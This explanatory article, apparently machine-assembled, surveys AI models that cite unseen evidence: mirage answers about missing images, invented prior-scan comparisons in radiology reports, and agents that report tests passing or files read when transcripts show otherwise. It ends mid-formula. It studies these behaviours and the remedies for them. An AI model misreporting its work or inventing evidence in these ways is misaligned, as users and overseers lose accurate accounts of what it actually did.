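# Fabricated references to unseen context in AI models: absent scans, missing files and unperformed checks

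## What counts as a fabricated reference to unseen evidence

AI models that write text sometimes refer to evidence they never received, or report work they never did. For example, a program that drafts radiology reports receives a patient's first chest X-ray and writes that the heart size is "unchanged". *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a user's photograph of a mole fails to upload, a chatbot may describe the mole anyway and suggest melanoma. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of what models report after a tool has failed, gives the example of a coding assistant that tells the user a set of software tests passed, although the test program crashed before it produced a result.

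The sentences are ordinary. Radiologists write "unchanged" every day, and tests often do pass, so a reader who has only the answer cannot tell a fabricated claim from the same claim based on real evidence.

### Context, tool calls and transcripts

To produce an answer, a language model takes in a sequence of tokens (short fragments of text), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process. The context is everything the model receives for a given response: instructions, the conversation so far, files, images, and output from other software. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design for handling images, in which a vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers and a learned projection maps these into the space the model uses for text tokens. The model then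 processes the image and the question as one sequence.

If the upload fails, the image's part of the sequence is missing, but the model still computes a next token as before. "The lesion has an irregular border" may well be a likely continuation of a question about a mole. The model can name the capital of France from the question alone because training stored general knowledge in its parameters, but those parameters can't contain a photograph taken this morning.

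To open a file or run a program, a model must write a request in a fixed format, called a tool call. Outside software carries out the request and places the output, called the tool result, in the model's context. An agent is a model that works through many such rounds towards a goal, and its transcript is the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and tool results.

Someone who has the context and the transcript can check whether the model had an earlier X-ray without knowing anything about the patient's heart, and whether a test run finished without knowing if the code works. Zhu and colleagues formalize this by describing each of their test scenarios as (*u*, *o*, *e*, *r*, *h*): the user's request *u*, the failed tool output *o*, the evidence *e* needed to complete the task legitimately, a feasible way to recover *r*, and the partial help *h* that is still possible. The model receives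 only *u* and *o*. A claim is unsupported when it requires something in *e* that is absent from *o*. For example, "The tests pass" is unsupported when *o* contains a crash, because the claim requires a completed test run.

### The definition

Unseen evidence is any image, document, tool result or earlier exchange that a response relies on but that was not in the context. A fabricated reference is a statement that presents unseen evidence as seen, or an unperformed action as performed. So two conditions have to hold:

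- An ordinary reader would take the statement to imply that the model had a particular item of evidence, or carried out a particular action.
- The context does not contain that item, or the transcript does not contain that action.

The second condition is almost routine to check, but the first takes some judgement because the reference is often implicit. For example, "unchanged" does not mention an earlier scan but makes no sense without one. Neither condition depends on whether the rest of the sentence is true.

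Several related errors look similar in writing. The table compares them using invented example sentences from a report on a patient's first chest X-ray.

| Sentence in the report | What is wrong | What a checker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "There is fluid at the base of the left lung" (the image shows none) | Wrong detail about a real image | The image, and someone who can read it |
| "Smith and Rao (2019) recommend a repeat scan" (no such paper exists) | Invented citation | A library search |
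| "The left lung has three lobes" (it has two) | False belief about the world | An anatomy book |
| "Unchanged from the previous study" | Fabricated reference | A list of what the model received |

An invented citation is the most borderline case. A model that gives only the citation is claiming that a paper exists. If it adds "I opened the paper and checked its figures" when it opened nothing, that addition is a fabricated reference, even if the paper is real.

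A fabricated reference is also distinct from an intentional lie. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true. Two of these conditions concern the speaker's mind. A transcript can show that the tests crashed, but not whether the model believed "pass" was false when it wrote it, or whether it had anything that deserves to be called an intention.

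### Inventing a detail and inventing the situation

Asadi and colleagues make a related distinction between hallucinations and mirages. They use *hallucination* to mean filling in ungrounded details "within a valid epistemic frame", as when a model makes up a citation in an essay or adds an object to its description of a real photograph. A *mirage* is an answer that describes an image the model never received and shows no sign of doubt. Its frame is false because the whole answer depends on the assumption that there is an image. Such an answer can be coherent, well reasoned and correct, so checking it for accuracy does not expose the fault.

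This distinction is useful, and the definition above relies on something like it, but whether it separates two different phenomena is open to dispute.

Whether a mirage differs from a hallucination depends on what one includes among the facts. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every use of the term presupposes a reference world, made up of possible states, possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules about which combinations can occur. Given a rule for resolving conflicts between sources, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Because the histories include logs, a statement about the model's own situation can be false in the same way as a statement about Paris, so an agent that claims to have clicked a nonexistent button is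 hallucinating. Liu and colleagues note that research on automatic summaries already counted text unsupported by the source document as hallucination, even when it was factually correct. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, also classifies both claims to actions missing from the agent's log and references to information the agent never received as hallucinations.

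Asadi and colleagues could reply that Liu and colleagues' rule requires a claim to be false, and "the lungs are clear", written when there is no image, is not obviously false. It might be unknown. The verdict depends on whether the evaluator also counts the implied claim that there is an image, and Liu and colleagues leave that choice to whoever designs the evaluation.

The boundary of the "false frame" is also unclear. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, adopt the distinction but extend *mirage* to cover an all-black image and a genuine image of the wrong thing, such as another patient's scan sent to the model by mistake. In both cases the model did receive an image. When two people labelled a sample of responses by hand, they disagreed on 13 of 140 cases with a blank image and on 46 of 140 with a wrong image of the right kind. This is roughly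 what one would expect, since a list of what the model received is no longer enough to decide and someone has to look at the image. If the model accurately describes the misrouted scan, the fault lies with the routing and the model has fabricated nothing.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also look for mirages when the right image is present. They label a response mirage-like if the model gives the same answer, in closely similar words, with and without the image. That label is a proxy, as they acknowledge, and two matching answers could both be honest readings of an easy question. Still, if a model can ignore an image it has, we can't tell which process produced an answer from whether an image was present. They hypothesize two processes, answering from the wording of the question alone and building a false visual representation internally.

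In one test, on the kinds of diagnosis that models produce, Asadi and colleagues supplied the false premise themselves. They included the line "number of image attachments: 1" in the prompt and attached nothing, and the model answered as if an image were there. Their main measurement leaves that line out, although a question like "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" still implies that there is an image. Their scoring also counts any answer that expresses doubt as not a mirage. "Probably melanoma, though the photo is a little dark" would therefore not be counted, although it is a fabricated reference under the definition used here.

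### Hard cases

If the hospital archive holds an earlier scan of the patient that nobody gave the model, "unchanged" is still a fabricated reference, even if it is accurate. A checker who looked in the archive would find the scan and might let the report through, so the checker has to compare the report with the model's context, not with the patient's history. If the model received a referral letter describing the earlier scan, it can write that the letter mentions fluid in March and that none is visible today, but it cannot write as though it had compared the two images.

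Guessing correctly doesn't stop a claim from being a fabricated reference. Zhu and colleagues score whether the evidence the model saw warrants a claim, not merely whether the claim matches a known answer. The traditional definition of lying treats accidental truth the same way. In a Sartre story retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prisoner trying to mislead his guards names a hiding place that happens to be the real one, and by that definition he lied. A guess can avoid being a fabricated reference if the model presents it without implying that it saw the evidence. "I have no image, but moles that change quickly need a doctor's attention" refers to nothing unseen. "The file has roughly 4,000 rows" does if the model never opened the file, because "roughly" expresses doubt about the number, not about whether the model looked.

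If an agent saw 40 lines of a 900-line file and writes "I read the file in full", it has presented 860 unseen lines as seen, which in principle counts as a fabricated reference here. "I looked through the file" is vague enough to let pass. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents' reports with their logs, uses a more lenient rule. It defines an overclaim as a final response that reports work the transcript shows the agent did not do, but never counts partial reading of a touched file as one. A file is touched once a single line found in no other file has entered the agent's context through a tool call, and seeing the filename is not enough. The rule is lenient because a targeted search can be a good way to do a review.

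Omissions are harder to classify. An agent that reviews half the files and does not mention the other half may well mislead its user, and Smyth and colleagues group such omissions with explicit overclaims as "misleading". But the agent has fabricated a reference only if it states or implies that its review was complete.

Claims can also pass from one agent to another. A main agent may hand part of its work to a subagent, which replies "all tests pass". Because that reply is now in its context, the main agent has support for saying "the subagent reports that the tests pass", but not "I ran the tests and they pass". If the subagent never ran them, the fabrication began there, and the main agent made it worse by dropping the attribution. Smyth and colleagues credit the main agent with whatever its subagents read, which is sensible when the question is what the whole system did. They also cite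 Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), on teams of agents in industrial work, has a separate category for an agent that acts or makes claims outside its role, where the content may be correct but comes from the wrong agent. Anyone counting fabricated references in such systems has to state whose context and whose actions they include.

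### Intent and the word "deception"

These verdicts deliberately ignore why the model wrote the sentence, because the output alone rarely reveals it. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the information and produce something plausible. It may have contrary evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The sentence is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as whether the model's behaviour changes when its incentives do, or what its internal activity encodes. By contrast, the transcript shows that the test run crashed.

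Leaving intent out of the definition has a drawback. Shi and colleagues point out that different causes call for different remedies: changes to the training signal may correct a habit that training produced by accident, while a model that misleads in pursuit of a goal calls for limits on its goals and ways to detect them. But one can first establish that a fabricated reference occurred and then argue about its cause.

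Researchers disagree on whether deception requires intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The scoring rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude ordinary mistakes and unsupported inferences unless there is evidence that the model misled deliberately. *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intent, but it does require a reliable causal chain in which the output induces a false belief, the recipient acts on it, and the model stands to gain. Shi and colleagues define deception by its effect alone, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. The report of passing tests could count as deception under Shi and colleagues' definition but not under the one in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*.

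OpenAI's definition of deception matters most in practice, because its published figures on missing images and broken tools appear under that heading. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as the case where the model's answer to the user "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". A mismatch between the model's account and its actual reasoning or actions is therefore enough, whether or not the model intended it or the user ended up with a false belief. This is broader than the usual meaning. In everyday speech, calling someone deceptive implies that they meant it, and many philosophers agree, using "mislead" for false beliefs that a speaker may cause by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that "deceive" is normally a success verb, meaning that you have been deceived only if you end up with a false belief.

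OpenAI's category of deception is also broad. In a later card, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tests for, though few people would call that deceit. OpenAI uses a separate word, "scheming", for a model that tries to hide aims that conflict with its developers' own. The labels overlap even within a single page. The GPT-5 card covers factual hallucinations and deception in separate sections, yet in the deception section OpenAI writes that earlier models would "hallucinate" answers about a missing image. A "deception rate" from that test measures how often a model misreports, and the event it counts is much the same as what Asadi and colleagues call a mirage.

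## Generated radiology reports that compare with absent scans

The cause of fabricated references is unusually easy to see in chest X-ray reporting because it lies in the training data. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* (Mamdouh, Attia and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual report generator, in which an image encoder processes the X-ray and passes the result to a text decoder, which writes the report. Developers train both parts on X-rays paired with the reports radiologists wrote about them. The main source of these pairs in this research is MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations.

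Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the model's input (in the simplest setup, a single image) and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the radiologist's report. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the words that the radiologist actually chose.

Radiologists, however, do not usually work from one image. Standard practice is to read an X-ray together with earlier images, earlier reports and the indication, which is the reason for the scan (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026, *MC-CXR*), so reports say what has changed. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords that often signal a comparison and found at least one in 173,822 reports, or 76.3%. "Unchanged" appeared in 28.5% of reports,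 "stable" in 19.0%, and "interval", as in "no interval change", in 18.5%. The total is only a rough guide, because it includes phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine", which describe a single image, and because the keywords did not include "new".

Suppose a radiologist compares two X-rays taken a week apart and writes "heart size unchanged". A developer then trains a model on that sentence paired with the second X-ray alone. The second X-ray doesn't show whether the heart has changed, or even whether an earlier X-ray exists, so the model can't learn when "unchanged" is appropriate. It can learn how often radiologists use the word, and its training loss is lowest if it predicts the word about that often.

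These sentences can do harm. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that a false "stable" can delay treatment and a false "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) illustrate a less obvious problem in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* with the sentence "cardiac size is unchanged". If there is no earlier scan to look up, the reader can't tell from this whether the heart is enlarged.

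### Counting invented comparisons

If a generator received only one X-ray, every comparison with another scan in its report is a fabricated reference. It is hard to decide which sentences are comparisons, and with thousands of reports to check, researchers mostly rely on word lists.

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) built RadTex, a small generator that works from the image alone. They searched its reports with simple text patterns and found references to earlier studies in 43.0% of them. The patterns they name, "prior" and "compar" (which matches "compared" and "comparison"), miss words such as "stable" and "unchanged", so the true share was probably higher.

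Banerjee and colleagues worked with radiologists to draw up a much longer list of 43 word fragments, and counted a sentence as a comparison if it contained any of them. By this count, 51.6% of the reports their generator produced for a test set of 1,383 examinations contained a comparison. This list instead overcounts comparisons, because "lower" matches "right lower lobe" and "remain" matches "the remainder of the lungs is clear".

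They also checked the list against human counts. A radiologist or radiology resident read 165 generated reports and counted the lines that referred to an earlier examination. The two counts matched for 135 reports, and the list's count was higher for 22 and lower for 8. The list averaged 0.76 such lines per report and the readers 0.63, so it overcounts by about a fifth. That seems accurate enough to compare two versions of one model, but not to put much weight on the exact percentages.

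Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a newer generator in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*. They trained MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google, to write reports from single images. They separately scored the two main parts of a report, the findings (what the radiologist observed) and the impression (a short summary with a diagnosis). They searched for 33 words and phrases that can indicate a comparison, and found them in 22.9% of the generated findings (611 of 2,668) and 43.8% of the impressions (1,734 of 3,955). This method probably overcounts too, because the list includes "increased" and "developing", which can describe a single image.

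The three generators can't be fairly ranked by these percentages because the word lists and inputs differ. Banerjee and colleagues gave their model the "comparison" line of the original report when there was one, and that line typically names the earlier examination. A model given that line has reason to mention an earlier X-ray, but not to write "unchanged".

### Deleting comparisons from the training text

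The obvious remedy is to remove the comparisons from the reports before training. Ramesh and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, a classifier picked out the sentences that referred to an earlier scan, and GPT-3, then a leading language model, rewrote them. In the second, a classifier called GILBERT marked which words to keep and which to remove, and software deleted the words marked for removal.

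To compare the methods, they corrected 103 reports by hand and set aside a fifth of them for testing. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method deletes words it should have kept or keeps words it should have deleted. GILBERT scored 0.84 and GPT-3 scored 0.56, though a test on about 20 reports is weak evidence for the gap. GPT-3 would also have cost an estimated $16,560 for the whole collection, so they used GILBERT.

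Deleting words left some sentences incomplete. "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" became "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." In another report, "recurrence of malignancy cannot be excluded" lost the word "recurrence". GILBERT also didn't remove every keyword. It reduced the number in the collection from 259,376 to 82,074, a fall of 68%, although some of those that remained were legitimate.

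Ramesh and colleagues then retrained an existing generator on the edited reports and named the result CXR-ReDonE. This type of generator selects existing reports or sentences from a collection by how well their numerical representations match the image, so a comparison can reach the output only if it is still in the collection. They tested it against 2,192 reports from which a radiologist and two medical students had removed or rewritten the comparisons. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the best version scored 0.235 after training on the edited text and 0.229 after training on the original. These scores are indirect evidence at best, because the researchers did not count the comparisons in the generated reports.

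Quigley and colleagues removed every sentence that matched their patterns from the training reports, retrained RadTex from scratch, and counted the references to earlier studies in its output, which fell by 99.8%. A clinical accuracy score also fell, by 4.0%. Software calculates this score by extracting diagnoses from the generated report and the radiologist's report and measuring how well they agree. Filtering slightly improved the image encoder, though. On a test of recognizing nine abnormalities, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the encoder scored 79.3 when trained on filtered reports and 78.7 when trained on unfiltered ones.

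The 99.8% figure comes from counting with the same patterns that cleaned the training text, so it shows only that the model stopped writing "prior" and "compared", not that it stopped making comparisons. A sample report from the final, filtered version of RadTex describes the outline of the central chest as "stable in appearance", which neither pattern would catch.

Even perfect deletion of comparisons can lose information, because a comparison often includes information about the patient's present state that can't always be recovered from the sentence. The medical team that edited the test reports for Ramesh and colleagues had instructions to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state, such as "heart size is abnormal". An editor needs information beyond the sentence to do that, and GILBERT can only delete text.

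The larger loss is the ability to compare scans. A nodule that has not grown in five years and one that appeared last month can look the same on today's X-ray, and the patient's treatment may depend on which it is. Li and colleagues argue that removing all comparisons from the training text permanently takes away a model's ability to describe change, even if it is later given the earlier scan. "Permanently" may be too strong, since a developer could retrain the model on real comparisons. But a hospital that wants a generator to follow patients over time would need that retraining, and would then need another way to prevent invented comparisons.

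### Penalizing comparisons

Banerjee and colleagues corrected the model after its original training. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of reports on the same examination to favor one over the other. To make the pairs, they took about 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports containing the fragment "compar" and had GPT-4 edit them line by line. GPT-4 kept lines without a comparison, rewrote lines that also described a current finding ("Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present") and deleted lines that contained only a comparison. The model was then trained to favor the edited reports over the originals.

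Call the preferred report y⁺ and the other y⁻. The input x is the X-ray plus the indication and comparison lines where available. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of it from before. The loss is

L = −log σ( β [log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x)] − β [log π(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes. The first bracket measures how much more probable the preferred report has become since training began, and the second does the same for the report to avoid. At the start both brackets are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred report by 2 and lowers that of the other by 3, then with β = 0.1, the value that Banerjee and colleagues used, the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), or 0.47.

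They worried that this formula would also punish the harmless lines in the report to avoid, so they added a weight. In place of log π(y|x) they used

f(π, y, x) = Σᵢ wᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

with wᵢ = 1 for text in lines that GPT-4 had rewritten or dropped, and wᵢ = γ everywhere else. With γ = 1 this is the standard method, and with γ = 0 the unedited lines have no weight at all. The worry was only partly justified. Up to the first edit the two reports are identical, so those lines add the same amount to both brackets and cancel out. Only unedited lines that come after an edit, and so follow different text in the two reports, can make a difference.

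The table gives results for the original model, a version with ordinary further training on the edited reports, and three versions with the penalty. The first two columns of numbers come from the word list. For the last two, a radiologist or resident read each version's reports on 33 examinations without knowing which version had written them. A major error is a discrepancy from the original report that would probably affect the patient's care.

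| Version | Reports with a comparison (word list, 1,383 examinations) | Comparison lines per report (word list) | Reports with a comparison (expert, 33 examinations) | Reports with a major error (expert, 33 examinations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 51.6% | 1.34 | 33% | 64% |
| Further training on edited reports | 56.0% | 1.28 | 45% | 61% |
| Penalty, γ = 1 | 27.4% | 0.42 | 24% | 64% |
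| Penalty, γ = 0.5 | 20.9% | 0.28 | 18% | 85% |
| Penalty, γ = 0 | 25.2% | 0.39 | 18% | 70% |

The penalty cut the number of comparison lines by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. Comparisons still remained in at least a fifth of the reports when counted with the word list, and in 18% to 24% when experts read them.

Whether it harms the rest of the report is less clear. With γ = 0.5, the share of reports with major errors rose from 64% to 85% (from 21 to 28 of 33). Banerjee and colleagues describe this as slightly worse clinical accuracy, which seems generous. The increase could be due to chance, but the same version also scored significantly lower than the original model over all 1,383 examinations (0.175 against 0.201) on an automatic measure of how well the clinical terms and their relations match those in the radiologist's report. The other two versions scored about the same as the original model.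 Part of the rise in errors may come from the way readers judged the reports. They checked each one against a radiologist's report that contained real comparisons, so leaving out a real deterioration could count as an error.

It is also odd that γ = 0.5 gave the fewest comparisons and the most errors, since one would expect its results to fall between those for γ = 0 and γ = 1. Some of the difference between the three versions is probably noise from the training runs or from the choice of which saved copy of each model to test, so I am not sure the weighting itself matters much.

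Further training on edited reports hardly reduced the comparisons (second row of the table), and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that cleaner data is not enough without the penalty. A simpler explanation may be that the edited reports still contained many comparisons. By their counts, GPT-4 removed only about 60% of them, which left 23,169 comparison lines in 19,806 training reports, or 1.17 per report. The model trained on those reports wrote 1.28 per report, roughly the rate in its training text, as one would expect from the loss. RadTex learned from text without any matching sentences and reproduced a rate near zero.

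The penalty has the same main drawback as deletion. In every training pair, the report with fewer comparisons is the preferred one, even when the input mentions an earlier examination, so the model learns to avoid comparisons whether or not it has grounds for them.

### Steering and filtering a finished model

Li and colleagues wanted a remedy that a hospital could switch off whenever an earlier scan is available. Their method, steering, changes the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes internally as it produces each token. It doesn't change the training text or the model's parameters. They collected 5,000 pairs of reports, each with one report that made comparisons and one that didn't, and recorded how the hidden states differed within each pair.

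Those differences mix the habit of comparing with medical content, because some findings attract words like "unchanged" more than others do. To separate the two, Li and colleagues had a language model sort the findings into groups such as improved, worsened and unchanged. They computed the main direction of difference in each group, made these directions perpendicular to one another and averaged them, in the hope that the medical content would cancel and the habit of comparing would remain. While the model writes, they push each hidden state h away from the resulting direction v:

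h′ = ‖h‖ · norm(h/‖h‖ + λv)

Here norm rescales a vector to length 1, so h′ has the same length as h. The negative number λ sets the strength of the push.

On BiomedGPT, a medical model for images and text, steering reduced the average number of sentences with a comparison per report from 0.22 to 0.16. A score for agreement with the radiologist's diagnoses rose from 0.224 to 0.321. But the share of words in comparison phrases barely moved, from 0.81% to 0.79%. On a second collection of reports, CheXpert Plus, that share rose from 15.8% to 17.2%, even though a classifier trained to detect comparisons gave the steered reports a better score. Another variant of the method raised the diagnosis score to 0.295 without changing the classifier's score or the share of comparison words, so most of the gain in diagnosis probably has little to do with removing comparisons.

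True findings also disappear in the sample outputs. In one case the radiologist reported pulmonary edema, which is fluid in the lungs. The original model's report described "interval progression" of the edema, and the steered model's report did not mention edema. Steering had no effect on another model, LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way LLaVA-Med combines image and text, but its reports already contained almost no comparison phrases, so there was little to suppress.

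Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, leave the model as it is and hold back its least reliable reports. For each X-ray they generate one report r and then ten more, r₁ to r₁₀, with some randomness in the choice of words. The uncertainty of r is

U = (1/10) Σₜ (1 − F(r, rₜ))

where F scores the agreement in medical content between two reports. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it has evidence for and to vary what it makes up. With a generator called RaDialog, rejecting the most uncertain 20% of reports raised the average factual accuracy of the rest by 10%. Wang and colleagues also applied the list of 43 fragments and found that comparisons became less common among the remaining reports, whereas rejecting reports at random made no difference.

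Someone then has to write the rejected reports by hand. The method also misses habitual errors. If a model writes "unchanged" in all eleven reports, the reports agree and the uncertainty is low. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they scored single sentences. The most uncertain sentence in a report was also the least accurate 82.9% of the time, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. They attributed the lower figure to confident hallucinations.

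### Supplying the earlier scan

One remedy is to give the model the earlier scan that the radiologist saw. Shruthi Bannur and colleagues did this with BioViL-T (2023) and MAIRA-2 (2024), which combine the current X-ray with an earlier one. Mamdouh and colleagues describe CT2RepLong, which does something similar for CT scans and also uses the earlier reports. Kang and colleagues note that MAIRA-2 and two later systems, MLRG and PriorRG, compare the current examination only with the one immediately before it.

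Kang and colleagues trained one version of MedGemma-4B with up to two earlier examinations and their reports, additional views of the chest, the indication and notes on imaging technique. They trained another version without this context, then tested both with the context withheld, so any comparison would be invented. Training with context reduced the share of findings sections containing a comparison from 22.9% to 10.7%, and the share of impressions from 43.8% to 25.8%.

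Supplying earlier scans in training reduces invented comparisons even when there are none at test time, probably because comparison words then tend to occur in training when the input includes an earlier examination, so the model can learn to connect the two. The connection is imperfect because a patient's first examination in the dataset may not be their first ever. Kang and colleagues show a report that calls a collapsed lung "new from prior exam" although the dataset holds no earlier study to go with it. Such examples still teach the model to invent comparisons and probably account for some of the invented comparisons that remain.

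Unlike deletion, this remedy still allows real comparisons, and it doesn't seem to make the reports less accurate. When MedGemma-4B had context in both training and testing, its score for agreement with the radiologist's findings, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 40.2 to 43.4 on the findings test set and from 52.7 to 57.1 on the impressions. Surprisingly little of that gain came from the earlier examinations, which raised the scores by 0.3 and 1.2 points when added, with the comparison line, to a model that already had all the other context. Kang and colleagues counted comparison words only when the context was withheld, so their count does not show how often the model misdescribes a change when it has the earlier scan.

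Supplied context can also be wrong. An archive may return another patient's scan, or an earlier report may contain a mistake. A report that compares today's X-ray with a misfiled one hasn't fabricated a reference, but it is no better for the patient. Lee and colleagues built MC-CXR to measure how easily such material misleads a model. For each of 240 cases, a radiologist confirmed the main finding on the current X-ray and chose a plausible wrong one. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, picked the finding from 12 options. They did this first from the X-ray alone and then with one piece of added context, which was either genuine or pointed to the wrong finding.

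The table covers only cases that a model got right from the X-ray alone. It gives the share that the model then got wrong, averaged over the ten models. The last column is the share of errors under misleading context in which the model chose the finding that the context suggested. A preliminary note is a draft report on the current X-ray, so a genuine one more or less contains the answer.

| Added context | Switched to a wrong answer, genuine context | Switched to a wrong answer, misleading context | Errors that match the suggested finding |
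| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Earlier scan (misleading version: another patient's) | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |

Lucky guesses may partly explain the high rates under genuine context, because a lucky answer can change when anything in the input changes. From the X-ray alone, the models were right in only 8.3% to 35.8% of cases, and random guessing among the 12 options would be right in 8.3%, so many of their correct answers were presumably lucky. The models also had to reply with a single letter, with no option to decline, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran with minimal reasoning. Comparing genuine with misleading context is therefore safer than relying on either rate alone. On that comparison, a false earlier report adds 33 percentage points and another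 patient's scan adds fewer than 7.

Most of the misleading effect, and most of the benefit, therefore comes from the text. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 23.7% from the X-ray alone, 33.2% with the genuine earlier report and 22.8% with the genuine earlier scan, so the old report helped but the old image gave no measurable benefit. If report generators behave the same way, one that receives both could write "unchanged" by paraphrasing the old report without comparing the images, and an auditor could not detect this from a list of its inputs.

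Instructions can reduce the errors that false text causes. Lee and colleagues reran GPT-5.5 on the 73 cases it had originally got right from the X-ray alone. With a false earlier report, it switched to a wrong answer in 40 of them. Telling it that the image was the primary evidence did not help, but telling it to prefer the image whenever the two disagreed reduced the number to 27. With a false preliminary note, the same instruction reduced the number from 56 to 30. They did not rerun the genuine reports with this instruction, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 had become better at spotting conflicts or had begun to ignore the text.

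## Why training produces references to unseen evidence

Radiology models refer to absent scans partly because the radiologists who wrote their training reports had earlier scans that the models never received. That can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots also describe photographs that failed to upload, and coding agents report that tests passed after a crash. Researchers have proposed three further causes. A model may treat its own words as evidence. Its training may give it little reason to use an image and no practice in responding when one is missing. Graders may also reward a guess, or a report of work that only looks finished. All four explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions and remedies.

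### Writers who saw more than the model

Let x be what the model receives, y the text it learns from, and h whatever the writer saw that the model does not, such as an earlier scan. The training loss is lowest when the model predicts

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(y | x, h) p(h | x)

This is an average of what writers would say in every situation compatible with x, weighted by how common each situation is.

In an invented example with 1,000 patients, 600 have an earlier scan. Radiologists mention it in 80% of those cases, so 480 reports, or 48% of the total, contain a comparison. A model that sees only today's X-ray, and can't tell which patients have an earlier scan, learns to write a comparison for 48% of patients, whether or not they have one.

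| | Earlier scan exists | No earlier scan | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Radiologists' reports with a comparison | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| Generated reports with a comparison | 288 | 192 | 480 |

The totals match, so the model has learned the habit perfectly. But it saw no earlier scans, so all 480 comparisons it generated are unsupported, and 192 of them (40%) refer to a scan that does not exist.

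Training also penalizes a model for being more cautious. A model that gives comparisons a probability of 48% has an average loss on this one choice of −0.48 ln 0.48 − 0.52 ln 0.52, or 0.69. If it gave them a probability of only 1%, its loss would be 2.22, and training would raise that probability towards 48%.

Real models will depart from these numbers. If today's X-ray shows a chest drain, an earlier scan is more likely, so a good model will shift its comparisons towards patients who have had one. Fewer comparisons will then refer to nonexistent scans, though all will remain unsupported. The rate of comparisons also depends on how software picks words from the model's probabilities. The example assumes random sampling, but Kang and colleagues always took the most probable next token. Under that rule, raising the probability of a comparison from 48% to 52% would take a model from never writing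 one to always writing one. The rate of comparisons in generated reports can therefore be well above or below the rate in the training text.

If hidden context is the cause, supplying the missing evidence in training should reduce invented references, as it did for Kang and colleagues. But they added several kinds of context at once, so the earlier scans may not explain the whole reduction. If the dataset has gaps, the model will still invent some references. Suppose the dataset in the example lacks the earlier scans of 150 of the 600 patients who had one. The training data then includes 550 patients who seem to have no earlier scan, and 120 of their reports (22%) still contain a comparison.

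Developers sometimes create the same gap on purpose. In on-policy self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The student sees a problem x and writes an attempt y, while the teacher sees the problem, a worked solution r and the student's attempt so far. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) gives the standard loss as the average, over positions t in the attempt, of

KL( p_teacher(· | x, r, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

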